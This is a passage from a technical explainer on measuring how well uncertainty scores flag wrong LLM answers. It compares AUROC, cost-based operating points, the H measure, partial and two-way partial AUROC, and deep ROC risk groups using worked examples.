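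A low error rate also means that most flags can be false alarms even at a modest FPR. When B catches all 50 errors, its FPR is 20%, so it also flags 190 correct answers, which make up 79% of its flags. With the same ROC curve and an error rate of 50%, that share would be only 17%. At an error rate of 5%, false alarms outnumber detected errors whenever the FPR is above 5.3%, even if the method catches every error.

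Real detectors can have this problem at every threshold their developers try. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested detectors trained on a Llama model's internal states. For false answers that drew on the model's real knowledge of a subject, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered TPR from 0.697 to 0.433 and raised specificity from 0.583 to 0.771. Even the strictest threshold therefore had an FPR of about 23%. Among the company's 1,000 answers, a detector with those rates would catch about 22 errors and raise 218 false alarms. For false answers unconnected to such knowledge, TPR stayed above 0.83, and specificity exceeded 0.96 at the strictest threshold. With those rates, the detector would catch at least 41 errors and raise fewer than 40 false alarms.

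### What do the mistakes cost?

A company that can hire more reviewers has to decide how many are worth paying for. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost of an operating point. In the terms used here, the cost per answer is

$$\pi\,(1-\text{TPR})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}\,c_{\text{false}},$$

where $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a missed error and $c_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm. Correct decisions cost nothing in this formula. If reviewing a wrong answer also takes time, we can subtract that expense from $c_{\text{miss}}$.

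Two operating points cost the same if the line between them has the slope

$$m = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{false}}}{\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The best operating point is where the highest line with this slope touches the ROC curve. On a smooth curve that bulges toward the top left, the curve has slope $m$ at that point. The curve is steeper to the left, so loosening the threshold there catches enough additional errors to outweigh the additional false alarms. Loosening it past the best point adds too many false alarms for the errors it catches.

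Provost and Fawcett give an example with five negative cases (here, correct answers) for every positive one. If both mistakes are equally bad, $m$ is 5, and the best point lies on a steep part of the curve near the left edge. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, $m$ is 1/5, and the best point is much further right.

For the company's 1,000 answers, $m$ is 19 when the two costs are equal. In the table below, a false alarm has a cost of 1, and each method uses the threshold that minimizes its cost.

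| Cost of a missed error | A: answers flagged | A: total cost | B: answers flagged | B: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 30 | 100 | 240 | 190 |
| 20 | 30 | 400 | 240 | 190 |
| 50 | 810 | 760 | 240 | 190 |

A misses 20 errors and B raises 190 false alarms, so B is the better choice if a missed error is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. AUROC does not take into account how bad each kind of mistake is.

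The company could also use both methods. Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull of all the available curves, the tightest boundary around them without dents, and show that only points on it can be optimal. In this example, the hull includes a straight line from A's point at 30 flags to B's point at 240. The company can reach the middle of that line by tossing a coin for each answer to choose between the two thresholds. On average, it would then flag 135 answers and catch 40 errors. With the same number of flags, A alone would catch 30 errors and B would catch none.

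All these reversals happen because the curves cross. If one curve is at least as high as another at every FPR, its method is at least as good for every capacity and every pair of costs, and AUROC ranks the two correctly. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, expects crossings to be common because researchers mostly compare similar methods and improve them in small steps. He cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a curve that dominated the others. Those were ordinary classifiers from the 1990s, but the reasoning also applies to uncertainty scores that differ only slightly.

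### Does AUROC imply different costs for different methods?

Hand's main objection applies even when curves don't cross. Suppose a user has converted the scores into accurate probabilities that each answer is wrong. Flagging an answer that is wrong with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. The user should therefore flag answers with $p$ above $c_{\text{false}}/(c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{miss}})$. Each ratio of costs has its own best threshold, which is 10% when a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm.

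Often nobody knows the costs when testing a method. An evaluator can then consider a range of cost ratios, find the lowest possible cost at each, and average these costs, giving more weight to the more likely ratios. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average. If we weight thresholds by how many answers have each score, and scale the two costs to add up to 1, the average minimum cost is

$$2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

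But two methods distribute their scores differently, so the same procedure weights the cost ratios differently for each method. Hand calls this incoherent because the relative harm of a missed error and a false alarm is determined by the problem and can't depend on the method. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimeters.

When a curve has dents, Hand's derivation uses its convex hull, which raises the area for the company's method A to 0.84 and for method B to 0.90. On its hull, A separates the answers into 30 that are certainly wrong, 780 that each have a 2.6% probability of being wrong, and 190 that are certainly correct. A threshold of 2.6% is optimal when a miss costs 38 times as much as a false alarm, so 78% of the weight falls on that ratio. The rest falls on extremes where the minimum cost is zero. B has 240 answers with a 21% probability of being wrong,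 which corresponds to a cost ratio of 3.8, and 760 that are certainly correct.

Comparing the two areas therefore means comparing A's cost at a ratio of 38 with B's cost at a ratio of 3.8. If both methods use the same ratio, A's total cost is 760 at 38 and 76 at 3.8, while B's is 190 at both.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every method. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average minimum cost to the same average for a score that carries no information. By default, the weights follow a symmetric curve over the miss's share of the two costs, $c_{\text{miss}}/(c_{\text{miss}}+c_{\text{false}})$, which peaks at one half and falls to zero at the extremes. On the company's answers, H is 0.60 for A and 0.07 for B, although B has the higher AUROC.

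This default gives only about 2.5% of the weight to cost ratios above 9.5, where B is better. That would be a poor choice for medical advice, where a missed error could easily be ten times as bad as an unnecessary check. Hand admits that the default is partly arbitrary and recommends that users who know more about their costs choose their own weights. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) describes a later default that treats mistakes on the rarer class as more serious. This later default gives about 16% of the weight to ratios above 9.5, and H becomes 0.59 for A and 0.22 for B.

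In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) reply that Hand's conclusion depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They consider this assumption too optimistic, because users may never look at an ROC curve and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next.

They instead pick an answer at random and use its score as the threshold, whatever the costs. They also treat every division of the total cost between the two mistakes as equally likely. If the weighting of costs already takes the error rate into account, the expected cost is

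$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}.$$

These assumptions don't depend on the method, so AUROC compares all methods on the same terms. The expected loss is 0.41 for A and 0.35 for B. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 0.25, because many of the random thresholds are bad.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the derivation as correct but find its assumptions implausible. They argue that if the threshold ignores the costs anyway, a single threshold suited to the average cost would do better than a spread of many values. In an earlier paper, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve...* (2013), they conceded that AUROC is coherent for screening, where a fixed number of cases can go to review. But using it there means assuming that a plan to screen out almost nobody is as likely as one to screen out almost everybody.

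So AUROC is incoherent only for users who set thresholds by weighing false alarms against missed errors. This criticism applies better to calibrated confidence than to semantic entropy, which isn't a probability. A user of semantic entropy would more naturally flag the few percent of answers with the highest entropy. AUROC is coherent for that user, but it still gives thresholds that flag 90% of correct answers as much weight as thresholds that flag 3%. The practical objection to unrealistic thresholds therefore applies whether or not AUROC is coherent. Neither side disputes that AUROC is a sound measure of ranking.

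### When the future use is unknown

People might apply a general uncertainty score to trivia or to prescriptions, with one reviewer or a hundred, so its developers may have no usable FPR range to aim for. The better method can also depend on the error rate. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, method B is better at error rates above one third and method A below that, even though neither curve changes. A developer who restricts the measure to low FPRs could discard the part of the curve that a later user cares about. A researcher who chooses the range after seeing the results could also pick one that favors a new method.

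In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) argue that the right measure depends on how the user will set the threshold. They compared a naive Bayes classifier with a decision tree. Naive Bayes had the higher AUROC (0.791 against 0.671) but the worse Brier score (0.328 against 0.231). They then computed the expected loss over all relative weightings of false positives and false negatives.

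| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at a probability of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the probability that the costs imply | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share flagged matches the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model is better only with the last method of setting thresholds, which uses the model's ranking and ignores its poorly calibrated probabilities. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that AUROC is the appropriate measure for this method, and the Brier score for the second. But they warn that it may be unrealistic to assume all costs are equally likely.

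This supports using AUROC for a first comparison of general-purpose scores. It is a much weaker reason to use AUROC alone in a paper that recommends a score for a hospital, because the authors could at least estimate the error rate and the time available for review.

### Do thresholds survive a change of questions?

A user with a clear target, such as catching 80% of errors, still has to find a threshold that meets it. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested how well thresholds for 19 uncertainty methods carry over to new questions. They chose thresholds on 500 labeled answers for target TPRs from 0 to 1, applied them to 1,000 answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, and averaged the absolute gap between the target and achieved TPRs.

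With Meta's Llama-3-8B, 17 of the 19 methods had an average gap below 0.05 when the threshold also came from TriviaQA. Many did worse when the threshold came from NaturalQA, another set of factual questions, or GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method (Llama-3-8B, tested on TriviaQA) | Threshold from TriviaQA | From NaturalQA | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
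| Agreement (degree matrix) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

If a threshold's TPR were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the target, the average gap would be one third. Stated confidence and P(True) were not far from that when their thresholds came from mathematics, which lends some support to Flach and colleagues' view that users often miss the best threshold. Semantic entropy stayed much closer to its targets, and with GPT-4o-mini its gap was smaller with thresholds from GSM8K (0.045) than from TriviaQA (0.060). Like AUROC, Bakman and colleagues' average has the weakness of giving every target the same weight, including targets that nobody would set.

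Researchers normally compute AUROC on one set of questions at a time, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on one set will work on another. Suppose an uncertainty score ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 for wrong trivia answers and from 0.2 to 0.4 for wrong mathematics answers, and within each set every correct answer scores lower than every wrong one. The AUROC is 1 on both sets, but a threshold of 0.5 catches every trivia error and no mathematics errors. A company with a fixed review capacity can partly avoid this problem by flagging the most uncertain 3% of each new batch, which requires no labeled answers.

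The ranking itself can also fail on new material. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a classifier to detect answers that a source text doesn't support. Its AUROC was 0.977 on HaluEval, a benchmark of deliberately generated hallucinations. On biomedical claims, without further training, its AUROC was 0.515, and it flagged almost every claim.

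Chundru and Biswas also found an improvement that barely changed AUROC. They ran the classifier 20 times on each answer with parts of the network randomly switched off, and averaged the results. Accuracy on 4,500 HaluEval answers rose from 91.3% to 93.2%, or about 85 more correct decisions, while AUROC rose only from 0.977 to 0.978. They explain that the ranking already had little room to improve and that most of the gain came from answers with scores near the threshold.

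This is possible, since lifting the curve by two or three points over a narrow range of FPR adds only about 0.001 to the area. But averaging may also have moved scores across a fixed threshold without improving their order much, in which case a better threshold for the original classifier might have achieved the same gain. The two measures diverge more for another of their detectors, which combined several signals and reached 93.1% accuracy, well above the original classifier's, but had an AUROC of only 0.960. Half of the test answers were hallucinated, so these accuracies would not carry over directly to a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

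Some researchers now report AUROC together with measures closer to actual use. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds the accuracy of flags at a fixed threshold and the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate within 20%. That limit has to suit the model. The company's model is wrong only 5% of the time, so it could answer every question and stay within 20%, and methods A and B would both score 100%.

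## How does partial AUROC measure only part of the curve?

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve within a chosen band of FPR. Two papers on medical statistics introduced it in 1989. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, wanted to compare diagnostic tests when only some false-positive rates are of interest. Thompson and Zucchini (1989), in *On the statistical analysis of ROC curves*, proposed measuring the area over any region a researcher specifies. For a band from $a$ to $b$,

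$$\text{partial AUROC} = \int_a^b \text{TPR}\; d(\text{FPR}).$$

Both papers assumed that each group's scores follow a bell curve on some common scale, which gives a smooth curve. Researchers can also measure the area under the observed curve directly. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011) describes a free software package that adds up the trapezoids under the curve within the band and interpolates where an edge of the band falls between two operating points.

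The area can't exceed the width of the band, so even a perfect method scores only 0.1 when the band covers FPRs from 0 to 0.1. Dividing the area by the width, $b-a$, gives the average TPR within the band.

Suppose a user of methods A and B would never flag more than a third of the correct answers, so the band covers FPRs from 0 to 1/3. Within it, method A's TPR is always 0.6, while method B's is 0 up to an FPR of 0.2 and 1 after that. The areas in the band are 0.200 for A and 0.133 for B, which give average TPRs of 0.60 and 0.40. A therefore has the higher partial AUROC, although B has the higher full AUROC (0.80 against 0.68). Outside the band, the area is 0.48 for A and 0.67 for B, so B's advantage in full AUROC comes entirely from thresholds that this user would never set.

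We can also read average TPR as a comparison between pairs of wrong and correct answers. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* (Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) expresses the partial area as the probability that a random wrong answer ranks above a random correct one and that the correct one falls within the band. Dividing by the band's width gives the probability that a random wrong answer ranks above a random correct answer from the band. For FPRs from 0 to 1/3, the band contains the third of correct answers with the highest uncertainty scores. So a method has a high partial AUROC only if its wrong answers rank above these correct ones.

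### Setting chance at 0.5

An average TPR of 0.40 for FPRs from 0 to 1/3 is well above chance, although an AUROC of 0.40 would be below it. The ROC curve of a random score follows the diagonal, where TPR equals FPR, so its average TPR in this band is about 0.17. The chance level depends on the band, and is 0.05 for FPRs from 0 to 0.1 and 0.83 for FPRs from 2/3 to 1.

McClish proposed a rescaling that puts chance at 0.5 and a perfect method at 1 in every band:

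$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{\text{area}-\text{min}}{\text{max}-\text{min}}\right).$$

Here min is the area under the diagonal within the band, $(b^2-a^2)/2$, and max is the band's width, $b-a$. For FPRs from 0 to 1/3, min is 0.056 and max is 0.333. The fraction is 0.52 for method A and 0.28 for method B, so the rescaled values are 0.76 and 0.64.

Within one band, the rescaling applies the same increasing linear function to every method's score, so it keeps their order but makes the differences between them look smaller. Method A's average TPR is 0.20 higher than B's, but their rescaled values differ by 0.12. In very narrow bands, the rescaling nearly halves the gap.

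In a medical example, Robin and colleagues wanted to predict which of 141 patients with a type of brain hemorrhage would do badly. They needed a test with few false alarms, so they limited FPR to 0.1. A neurological grading scale had a partial area of 0.031, compared with 0.005 for chance and 0.1 for a perfect test. Its average TPR over this range was therefore 31%, and its partial area rescales to 0.637. A reader who mistook 0.637 for an ordinary AUROC might not realize that the scale misses, on average, more than two thirds of the bad outcomes at these FPRs.

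### A band of TPR

Other users need to catch nearly every error and want to know how many false alarms this will cause. They can restrict TPR and measure the area to the right of the curve:

$$\text{horizontal partial AUROC} = \int_c^d (1-\text{FPR})\; d(\text{TPR}).$$

Dividing by $d-c$ gives the average specificity within the band.

The idea goes back to *A Receiver Operating Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic Tests* (Jiang and colleagues, 1996), which argues that the full area is not a meaningful summary when doctors need high sensitivity (the medical name for TPR). Its partial area index covers TPRs from a chosen minimum up to 1. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) defines the horizontal area for a band with any two endpoints, which Walter had suggested.

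TPRs from 2/3 to 1 cover the third of errors with the lowest uncertainty scores. Method A ranks these errors above only one of the five correct answers, so its average specificity in this range is 0.20. Method B ranks them above four, so its average specificity is 0.80.

A band of low FPRs suits users who can tolerate few false alarms. For the company that can review only 30 answers a day, the band ends at an FPR of about 3.2%, and the average TPR within it is 0.60 for A and 0 for B.

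A band of high TPRs suits users for whom missed errors are especially harmful, such as a pharmacy that uses a model to check doses. In their mammogram example, Jiang and colleagues assumed that finding a cancer matters more than avoiding an unnecessary biopsy, and considered only TPRs above 0.9. Carrington and colleagues recount that the computer's curve was significantly higher than the radiologists' in this band (p = 0.03), but the difference in full AUROC was not significant (p = 0.21).

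An average specificity still has to be combined with the error rate to show how many of the flags would be false alarms.

### Limits on both rates

A limit on FPR does not guarantee a useful TPR. Method A has the higher partial AUROC for FPRs up to 1/3, but in that range it catches at most 60% of the errors. Someone who must catch at least two thirds could not use it at any of these FPRs.

*Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* (2015) therefore proposes a measure with explicit limits on both rates. If TPR must be at least $\alpha$ and FPR at most $\beta$, the acceptable operating points form a rectangle in the top left corner of the ROC plot. The two-way partial AUROC is the area under the curve inside this rectangle:

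$$\int_0^\beta \max(\text{TPR}-\alpha,\,0)\; d(\text{FPR}).$$

With $\alpha$ = 2/3 and $\beta$ = 1/3, the rectangle has an area of 1/9. Method A's curve passes below the rectangle, so Method A scores 0. Method B's curve enters the rectangle at an FPR of 0.2, and the area under it inside the rectangle is 0.044, or 40% of the rectangle.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a quick way to calculate the same area from measures that standard software already provides:

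$$\text{FPR-band area} + \text{TPR-band area} - \big(\text{AUROC} - \alpha(1-\beta)\big).$$

For method B, the formula gives 0.133 + 0.267 − (0.80 − 0.444) = 0.044. The formula is valid only if the curve passes through the rectangle, and otherwise the correct value is 0. Method A's curve misses the rectangle, so its value is 0, although the formula would give 0.031.

The two-way measure is most useful when minimum requirements are already set. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite the World Health Organization, which requires community screening tests for tuberculosis to have a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 70%. For rapid COVID-19 tests, the minimums are 80% and 97%. The rectangles that meet these requirements cover 3% and 0.6% of the ROC plot.

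Two-way partial AUROC can compare methods that meet the requirements at some point on the curve. But a method that just misses them gets 0, the same score as a method that is no better than chance, so developers of weaker methods can't use it to track progress.

Researchers also rescale the two-way area in different ways. *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* divides it by the part of the rectangle that the curve spans. This is equivalent to an ordinary AUROC on only the cases that score between two thresholds. Method B would then get a perfect 1 instead of 0.40, because the correct answer it ranks first falls outside that range, and every error within the range ranks above every correct answer.

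### TPR at one fixed FPR

A simpler option is to report TPR at a single FPR. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed this measure and its counterpart, FPR at a fixed TPR, five years before partial AUROC appeared. Partial AUROC approaches TPR at a single FPR as the band narrows. Robin and colleagues describe a test at a fixed specificity as equivalent to a partial AUROC test over a very small range.

Reporting TPR at a fixed FPR is still common. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) does this for detectors of machine-written text, for which a false positive means mislabeling a person's writing. The paper limits how much any single word fragment can affect a detector's score. When human passages replaced a fifth of the machine text, this limit raised one detector's average TPR from 58.8% to 85.7% at a target FPR of 5%. The measure is easy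 to understand because it gives the share of machine texts caught at a stated rate of false accusations.

Li and colleagues also chose their thresholds on separate human texts and then checked the FPR on the test texts. For that detector, the FPR averaged 4.48% before the change and 4.82% after. Partial AUROC doesn't include such a check, because evaluators normally calculate the TPR and FPR from the same test data.

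The drawback of comparing methods by their TPR at a single FPR is that the result can depend heavily on which FPR is chosen. At an FPR of 0.19, method A catches 60% of the errors and method B catches none. At 0.21, A still catches 60%, but B catches all of them. The average TPR from an FPR of 0 up to the limit is less sensitive, and B's average rises only from 0 to 0.05 when the limit moves from 0.19 to 0.21.

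The two kinds of measure can also disagree on real data. McClish compared how one reader rated head scans with and without knowing the patients' clinical history. According to Carrington and colleagues, the two curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. This may be because the history helped mainly near the upper end of the range.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
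|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Average TPR, FPR from 0 to 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The same, rescaled | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average specificity, TPR from 2/3 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Two-way area as a share of the rectangle | 0 | 0.40 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1 | 0.60 | 0 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.3 | 0.60 | 1 |

If a user knows the FPR they will accept, TPR at that rate is the most direct measure. Partial AUROC is better when they know only a range, but it gives equal weight to every FPR in that range, just as AUROC does over the whole axis. A company that expects to work at an FPR between 0.15 and 0.30 has little reason to include lower FPRs. Over that range, the average TPR is 0.60 for A and 0.67 for B, so B has the higher partial AUROC.

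### What happens if correct answers are the positive class?

Treating correct answers as the positive class leaves the full AUROC unchanged but changes which part of the curve a given band covers, because TPR then means the specificity of error detection and FPR means the share of errors that go unflagged.

Flagging at most 10% of correct answers means an FPR of up to 0.1 if wrong answers are the positive class, but a TPR of at least 0.9 if correct answers are. If a paper treats correct answers as the positive class, an FPR of up to 0.1 means that at most 10% of wrong answers go unflagged, which is a TPR of at least 0.9 in the terms used here. Two papers can therefore both report partial AUROC for FPRs up to 0.1 while one measures how well a method avoids false alarms and the other measures how well it avoids missed errors.

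McClish suggested reversing the classes to examine high TPRs with a tool that only accepts an FPR band. One such tool is scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score*, a Python function for computing AUROC. Its documentation says that setting the max_fpr option returns the "standardized partial AUC" from an FPR of 0 up to that value.

The code shows what this means. In the copy at CausalML's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking*, the function cuts the curve off at the limit, interpolates a last point there, computes the area, and applies McClish's rescaling with $\text{min} = \beta^2/2$ and $\text{max} = \beta$, where $\beta$ is the limit. The result is neither the raw area nor the average TPR. To recover the average TPR from a returned value $s$, we can calculate

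$$\frac{\beta}{2} + (2s-1)\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2}\right).$$

With a limit of 1/3, the function returns 0.64 for method B, which the formula converts back to an average TPR of 0.40. A reader who mistook 0.64 for the average TPR would think that B catches 64% of errors in this band.

scikit-learn treats the class with the greater label as positive. The same two rankings therefore give different results depending on how the evaluator codes the labels:

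| Label coded as 1 | Score supplied | Band measured, with errors as positives | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Uncertainty | FPR from 0 to 1/3 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Correct | Confidence | TPR from 2/3 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

Without max_fpr, both versions return 0.68 for A and 0.80 for B, so a check of the ordinary AUROC would not reveal the difference.

The interpolation matters for coarse scores. In the earlier example, the model drops below full confidence on 20% of its wrong answers and 4% of its correct ones. If all of these answers have the same stated confidence, the curve starts with a straight line to an FPR of 0.04 and a TPR of 0.20, and an FPR limit of 0.02 cuts that line in half. The average TPR up to the limit is 0.05, but the points being averaged can only be reached by flagging tied answers at random.

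A paper should therefore state its positive class, the band, and whether it rescaled the area. *One Model, Two Precisions* states that wrong answers are the positive class, that the band covers FPRs up to 0.2, and that it rescales the area so that chance is 0.5. The band is meant for cases in which abstaining has serious downsides, but it would be too wide for the company that can review only 30 answers a day.

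### Can partial AUROC mislead?

Carrington and colleagues object that partial AUROC reflects the width of the specificity range but not the values in it. They cite a medical paper by Mallett and colleagues, which called two tests equally effective because their partial areas were similar. The tests had nearly identical sensitivity, but one had a specificity of 78 to 95% and the other 50 to 60%.

This is a serious mistake when someone compares areas from different bands. It can't happen when every method uses the same band, because the specificities are then the same for all methods. Partial AUROC also rewards a method for catching errors at a lower FPR within the band, since a curve that rises earlier has more area under it.

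Carrington and colleagues credit Walter with a related criticism, that partial AUROC treats the two classes differently. It averages TPR, while the correct answers only set the edges of the band. This is acceptable for a user with a fixed limit on false alarms. Other users can also report average specificity, or use the concordant partial AUROC, which combines the two areas.

The rescaled value can mislead when a curve crosses the diagonal. Between FPRs of 0 and 0.2, method B catches no errors, yet its rescaled value is 0.44, which looks only slightly worse than chance. If the band ends at about 0.225 instead, the value is exactly 0.5, the same as for a random score, even though B catches no errors over most of the band and every error near the end.

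Carrington and colleagues add that the rescaled area can be negative. With McClish's formula, this can happen only for bands that start to the right of 0, since the lowest possible value for a band that starts at 0 is $(1-\beta)/(2-\beta)$. The R function described in *specificity_indexes* returns no value by default when a curve breaks the bounds that the rescaling assumes. *Rethinking an ROC partial area index for evaluating the classification performance* (Vivo, Franco and Vicari, 2018) proposes a different index for the same range of low FPRs.

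The problem affects comparisons with chance, but the rescaling preserves the order of methods within one band. A paper can address the problem by also reporting the average TPR and showing the curve.

It is harder to guard against someone choosing a band to favor one method. For a band from 0 to $\beta$, method A has the higher average TPR if $\beta$ is below 0.5, and method B if it is above 0.5, so someone could choose a band that made either method win. Robin and colleagues found that the choice of band also changed the comparison on real data. For FPRs up to 0.1, the neurological scale and a protein in the blood had almost the same partial area, at 0.031 and 0.030 (p = 0.8). For TPRs of at least 0.9, the areas were 0.043 and 0.014 (p = 0.005). They accepted the first result because they had needed a test with few false alarms from the start.

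*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial AUROC can depend strongly on the selected range and may lack statistical power. This makes it tempting to widen the range after an inconclusive result. *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties* recommends balancing practical and statistical needs when designing a study, and McClish fixed the range of FPRs in advance.

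Choosing the band before seeing any results is the best safeguard, especially if the choice follows from a stated review capacity or cost. Researchers who have no such basis can plot the average TPR for every upper limit from 0 to 1, so that readers can look up the limit that applies to them. For methods A and B, the two lines would cross at 0.5. Full AUROC also uses a band, from 0 to 1, which suits very few users. But because everyone uses the same band, nobody can adjust it to favor their own method, so a paper that reports partial AUROC should also report full AUROC.

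## What does deep ROC analysis add by dividing the curve into risk groups?

Partial AUROC measures only one band of the curve. Deep ROC analysis divides the whole curve into bands, called risk groups, and reports the same measures for each, which shows where on the curve a method does well. Carrington and colleagues proposed it in 2021, mainly for medical tests.

### Choosing the groups

The analyst decides which part of the curve matters most, then sets the group boundaries. Equal bands of FPR give each group the same number of correct answers, equal bands of TPR give each the same number of wrong answers, and equal percentile ranges of predicted risk give each the same total number of answers. The uncertainty score serves as the predicted risk, so the high-risk group contains the most uncertain answers and lies at the left end of the curve.

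Carrington and colleagues require scores to be probabilities, by design or after calibration, when using percentiles of predicted risk. But a percentile depends only on the order of the scores, so semantic entropy would work just as well.

The deep ROC analysis paper recommends at least 25 cases in each group, and preferably 50. The analyst then reports average TPR, average specificity and the concordant partial AUROC for every group. The paper also recommends reporting average precision, to show how often flags are right at the actual error rate, and a calibration plot with the same groups.

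The main examples in the deep ROC paper use thirds of FPR, which would be too wide for many uses of an uncertainty score. The company can review only 30 answers a day, but the first third of FPR includes 317 correct answers.

### Why one average can't compare groups

Method A (W W W C C C C W W C) has an average TPR of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.84 in the three thirds of the FPR range, from left to right. Method B (C W W W W W C C C C) has 0.40, 1.00 and 1.00. Average TPR can't fall from one group to the next, because the ROC curve never goes down. Even a random score has averages of 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83. Average specificity falls from left to right.

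Neither measure can therefore show where a method is strongest. A reader who treated average TPR like AUROC would wrongly conclude that nearly every method works best on the answers it ranks as safest.

### Combining the two areas

The concordant partial AUROC combines a group's vertical and horizontal areas. If the group covers the part of the curve where FPR goes from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and TPR from $y_1$ to $y_2$, the vertical area $V$ is the partial AUROC for that range of FPR, and the horizontal area $H$ is the horizontal partial AUROC for that range of TPR.

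Carrington and colleagues (2020) define the concordant partial AUROC as $(V+H)/2$. Over the whole curve, $V$ and $H$ each equal the AUROC, so their sum is halved to avoid counting the area twice. The concordant partial AUROCs of all the groups add up to the full AUROC.

These areas depend on the size of the group. Dividing the sum of the areas by the sum of the widths gives a normalized value, which we can call the group value:

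$$\text{group value} = \frac{V+H}{(x_2-x_1)+(y_2-y_1)}.$$

In the first third, method A's curve rises along the left edge to a TPR of 0.6 and then stays flat to an FPR of 1/3. The vertical area is 0.2 and the horizontal area is 0.6. The group is 0.333 wide in FPR and 0.6 wide in TPR. The group value is the sum of the areas divided by the sum of the widths, 0.8/0.933, or 0.857.

| Method and FPR range | Vertical area | Horizontal area | Half the sum | Sum of widths | Group value |
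|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0 to 1/3 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.933 | 0.857 |
| A, 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| A, 2/3 to 1 | 0.280 | 0.080 | 0.180 | 0.733 | 0.491 |
| A, whole curve | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 2 | 0.680 |
| B, 0 to 1/3 | 0.133 | 0.800 | 0.467 | 1.333 | 0.700 |
| B, 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| B, 2/3 to 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
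| B, whole curve | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 2 | 0.800 |

AUROC is the average of the group values, each weighted by the sum of that group's widths. A random score gets about 0.5 in every group and a perfect score gets 1, so we can compare a method's group values with each other and with its AUROC. Method A has its highest group value among the most uncertain answers, where method B has its lowest.

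### Do the papers use this formula?

The 2021 paper gives a different formula, the plain mean of average TPR and average specificity. For method A's first group, that would give 0.80 instead of 0.857. It would give no value for the second group, because TPR doesn't change there and an average over a range of zero width is undefined.

The 2020 paper divides the sum of the vertical and horizontal areas by the sum of their widths. It tested a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on breast cancer data from Ljubljana. In the first third of FPR, the vertical area was 0.213 with a width of 0.33, and the horizontal area was 0.777 with a width of 0.84. Dividing the summed areas by the summed widths gives 0.846. The paper reports 0.845, which confirms that it uses this method, since dividing each area by its own width and taking the mean would give 0.785. The concordant partial AUROCs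 of the three groups were 0.495, 0.174 and 0.179, which add up to the AUROC of 0.848.

*MRC-GAT* (Khalvandi, Izadi and Chalechale, 2026), a study of Alzheimer's diagnosis, also gives the formula with combined widths. The 2021 paper seems to have used both versions, which affects how to read its case studies.

### Counting pairs in a group

In medicine, the C statistic is AUROC expressed as the share of pairs, each with one wrong and one correct answer, that the score orders correctly. Carrington and colleagues' partial C statistic extends this to a single risk group. It compares each wrong answer in the group with all the correct answers, and each correct answer in the group with all the wrong ones, so a pair counts twice if both its answers are in the group.

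Method A's first group contains three wrong answers. Each ranks above all five correct answers, so 15 of 15 pairs are in the right order. The group also contains a third of the five correct answers, or 1.67. Pairing these with all five wrong answers gives 8.33 pairs, of which 5 are in the right order. In total, 20 of 23.33 pairs are in the right order, which is again 0.857.

Deep ROC analysis differs from computing an ordinary AUROC on only the answers whose scores fall in one bin. The table below splits each ranking into its five most uncertain and five least uncertain answers.

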